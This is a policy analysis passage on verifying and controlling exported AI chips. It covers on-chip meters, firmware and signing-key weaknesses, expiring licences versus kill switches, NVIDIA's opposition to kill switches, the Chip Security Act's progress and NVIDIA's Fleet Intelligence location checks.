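An owner with a laboratory and plenty of chips can ruin some of them while learning how to defeat the rest. How much one success helps the owner depends on the design, and Ansari compares three ways of building a meter into a chip. Petrie's thousands of small off-switches leave no single target, but they have no protective boundary, so each one is physically exposed. A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to protect, but the whole design then depends on that one processor. The cheapest option is to reuse the performance counters that chips already have. Ansari rates this the weakest against an adversary, because chipmakers built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. The counters might still be adequate for domestic rules that cloud companies are willing to follow.

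A firmware flaw can be worse than someone physically breaking into a chip, because whoever finds the flaw may be able to use it on every chip of the same type without opening any of them. The manufacturer can usually issue a fix, but an owner who benefits from the flaw has good reason not to install it. The first instructions a chip runs are often permanent, which protects them from tampering but also means that mistakes in them can't be fixed. In 2018, researchers disclosed such a flaw in the NVIDIA processor inside the Nintendo Switch games console. It could be corrected in new consoles but not in the millions already sold.

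Signing keys are another weak point because they can be stolen. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole internal data from NVIDIA, including two old certificates for signing software, and criminals soon used the certificates to make malware look genuine. A thief with a regulator's licensing key could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely. The theft of a key that signs shutdown commands would be more dangerous, since the thief could turn off other people's machines.

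According to Ansari, Petrie's off-switches keep the regulator's public keys in permanent memory. This prevents an attacker from substituting a different key, but presumably also prevents the regulator from replacing one after a theft. Petrie advises keeping backup keys in several places, which protects against loss but gives thieves more opportunities to steal one.

### Switching off working machines

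On 6 December 2018, mobile networks in several countries failed because of software from the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson, although nobody had attacked the equipment and it wasn't broken. Ericsson traced the problem mainly to an expired certificate, a signed digital document that has an end date and that the software needed to run. In Britain, O2's network lost mobile data for most of a day, affecting about 32 million people.

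A chip stops in much the same way when its licence expires, whether a regulator refused the renewal or a clerical mistake prevented it. Suppose 100,000 chips have 30-day licences, their owners renew on the last day, and the licensing office goes offline for three days. If the expiry dates are spread evenly over the month, about 10,000 chips stop. If all the licences expire on the same day during the outage, all 100,000 stop.

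Early renewal would prevent both outcomes. If owners renewed with ten days left, a three-day outage wouldn't stop any chips, though a thief could use any stolen chip for at least ten days. Accidental loss of contact therefore seems manageable. Early renewal helps much less if the office deliberately refuses to renew, because it only postpones the shutdown.

Many tamper sensors can also trigger falsely at the same time. The earlier estimate of about three false triggers a week among 16,000 enclosures was based on the assumption that each occurred independently. But a failed cooling system could overheat a whole hall of enclosures in an afternoon, and a faulty firmware update could make thousands of sensors misread normal conditions. If the sensors were set to destroy the chips, one such fault could destroy a whole hall of them, which is a strong reason to reserve permanent damage for cases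 where a missed breach would be catastrophic.

### The Clipper chip

Both sides of the policy dispute cite the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications. The National Security Agency designed it so that the government could obtain a copy of each chip's key and decrypt what the user sent. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The government gave up the programme after fierce opposition.

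Blaze's discovery points to the risk that the people a control is aimed at will escape it, though the case is often told as a warning that criminals will find any back door. Few people ever used the chip, so the case provides little evidence about how often outsiders would have stolen the keys. It is better evidence about trust, since many customers didn't want a product that their own government could unlock, and foreign customers had even less reason to want one.

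### Should the check be in the chip at all?

Some of these problems would be easier to manage if a device separate from the AI chip did the checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares the two approaches for treaties between rival states. Features built into a chip could eventually give the most accurate picture of what it is doing, but each country would have to trust a chip that its rival may have designed or made. If the features turned out to be insecure, the chips themselves might need replacing.

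Engineers could add separate devices to existing chips and design these devices for security from the start. One kind, a network tap, intercepts the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can check whether it matches the work the owner has declared. Another kind measures physical quantities such as power use. For example, power readings might imply that a site could have done 10²⁵ operations in a month, while repeating samples of the declared work accounts for only 8 × 10²⁴. Inspectors would then ask how the site used the other fifth of its computing power.

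These methods also have gaps. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, partly from power and network use, but nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the work. Nobody has published a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use alone. Separate devices may need a small, trusted group of computers to analyse their data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that a determined state could probably get around both built-in and separate checks until research makes substantial progress.

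The distinction is also less clear than it sounds, because the same report classifies flexHEG as a network tap. The important difference is whether a broken checking device can be replaced, or ignored for a while, without losing the AI chip. A broken power meter, for example, can be swapped in an hour while the chips keep running.

Defenders of on-chip mechanisms can fall back on Petrie and Aarne's case for tamper evidence and inspections. These measures work well against physical attacks but poorly against firmware flaws, which an attacker may be able to exploit without touching the seal. A treaty would therefore do better to combine several kinds of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers, including whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. These two need little new technology, though their value depends on how many people know about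 a violation and how loyal those people are.

The report also urges caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A separate meter that cannot stop the chip avoids that problem.

### Three mechanisms that the debate confuses

Public arguments about "tracking" and "kill switches" often run together three mechanisms that fail in different ways.

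| | Location check | Expiring licence | Remote shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops the chip | Nothing | A missing renewal | A command |
| What happens if contact is lost | The chip keeps working, but nobody can confirm where it is | The chip slows or stops when its allowance runs out | The chip keeps working and the command can't reach it |
| What a stolen key allows | Faking a chip's location | Keeping smuggled chips running | Turning off other people's chips |
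| Main risk to honest owners | Mistaken suspicion | An outage or a refusal at the licensing office | A mistaken or hostile command |

A *geofence* combines a location check with automatic disabling, so the chip stops working if it leaves the permitted area. An expiring licence can also act as a slow kill switch, because the issuer can stop the chip by refusing to renew the licence. Most objections to remote shutdown therefore also apply to licences, although the delay before expiry gives the owner time to complain. These objections don't apply to a location check that can't disable the chip.

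### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator asked the company to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents, and cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips.

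Within a week NVIDIA responded with a public post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which didn't mention China and was covered by Export Compliance Daily (2025). In it, the company says that its chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have any. It says its processors are used in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as data centres, and argues that a built-in control would be a permanent flaw that users couldn't remove and a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

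This is a strong argument against remote shutdown. If one command can reach every chip, a single theft or mistake puts them all at risk, and a foreign hospital or bank would have to trust the US government both to protect the command and not to abuse it. China's questions also suggest that such a control can damage trust before anyone builds it. A buyer can't easily prove that a chip lacks a hidden switch, so even publicly discussing adding one can make existing products look suspicious.

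The argument is weaker against a rule limited to the most advanced data-centre chips, which would leave out much of the equipment on NVIDIA's list. NVIDIA also already has a central point of control, because its chips accept firmware that it has signed. A bad update could presumably disable a great many of them today. However, owners can usually decide when to install an update, and a kill switch wouldn't give them that choice.

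### The supporters' answer

The Chip Security Act is a US bill meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China and other restricted destinations. Its supporters agree with NVIDIA about kill switches and say the bill doesn't require any. In a publication also titled *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

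The quoted words only prevent the government from using this Act to demand a kill switch, which is narrower than the explicit ban the Center describes. A company could still build one, and a later law could still require one. Someone who worries that location checks are a first step towards disabling chips therefore still has reason to worry, but the clause is enough to rebut the charge that this bill would put kill switches in chips.

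The Center's example of how to comply is a ping, the timed exchange of messages that can establish a chip's maximum distance from a trusted server. The Center says a software update could add this to existing chips without revealing what they compute, and that the chips would keep working normally even if moved. Companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

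Supporters' best argument is that without location checks, a government can't tell where chips end up, so it has to either restrict sales to whole regions, including many honest buyers, or accept smuggling. The Center cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. Location checks could increase exports if they made a sale to Malaysia, for example, easier to trust.

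A ping locates a chip only roughly, though. The Center gives an accuracy of about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for a figure of 20 miles at best. Either is enough to show that a chip in Kuala Lumpur isn't in Shanghai, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Voltgrid News adds that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, and that the check doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia over the internet would therefore pass the check.

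The industry's main objection has been feasibility. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety says that prototypes already run on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Trade associations have also objected that many data centres aren't connected to the internet. The bill allows for this by accepting on-site audits and certifications from US-headquartered companies that control the chips.

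### The text of the Act and its status

Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025. Later that year, the Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga drafted a version to attach to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed another version in March 2026.

The March text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from the Act becoming law to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them illegally. The term covers software, firmware and hardware, but also physical measures such as periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would decide which of these to require, so the Act could lead to pings from every exported chip or only to physical audits.

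Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections needn't be random or unannounced, and that an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. The earlier calculation about random inspections holds only if the owner can't choose which chips the inspectors see.

A June 2026 version, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published as a proposed amendment, gives the department a year to issue a final rule. The rule may require notice to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security when a check fails, but these provisions don't require the chip to stop working. The text also calls for flexibility in countries whose privacy or data laws make reporting difficult.

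In July 2026, the Act was set to go into the Senate's defence bill with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Those two bills would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

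The last important approval came on 3 December, when Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the defence bill, which they expected to release within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances looked good. But it was not yet law, and the final wording, including the clause on kill switches, could still differ from the earlier texts.

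Until the Act passes and rules can be made under it, the Commerce Department is using its existing powers. In November 2026 it issued an interim final rule, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the first policy response to the scandal over NVIDIA's exports. The department also has new rules on remote access to chips, which address the rental problem that location checks miss.

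### What NVIDIA has offered since

NVIDIA has moved a long way towards location checks without changing its position on kill switches. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In early November 2026, NVIDIA reportedly made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery and to apply the new remote-access rules worldwide.

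Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before Scott's committee. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) shows that senators of both parties questioned him about smuggling and sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), Huang conceded that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China but maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls.

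Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, which makes it hard to keep arguing that location checks are infeasible. But its record comes from cooperative customers, so it doesn't show whether the checks would catch a smuggler trying to deceive them. Voltgrid News notes that the software relies on signed reports, which work only on NVIDIA's two newest generations of data-centre chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That excludes the H100s and other older chips already abroad.

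The offer also departs somewhat from the 2025 post, in which NVIDIA defended "optional software features, controlled by the user", because the software is no longer optional for these customers. NVIDIA hasn't said when they must comply or what happens if they refuse. It could stop selling to them, which would put commercial pressure on them without giving anyone the power to turn off chips they already own.
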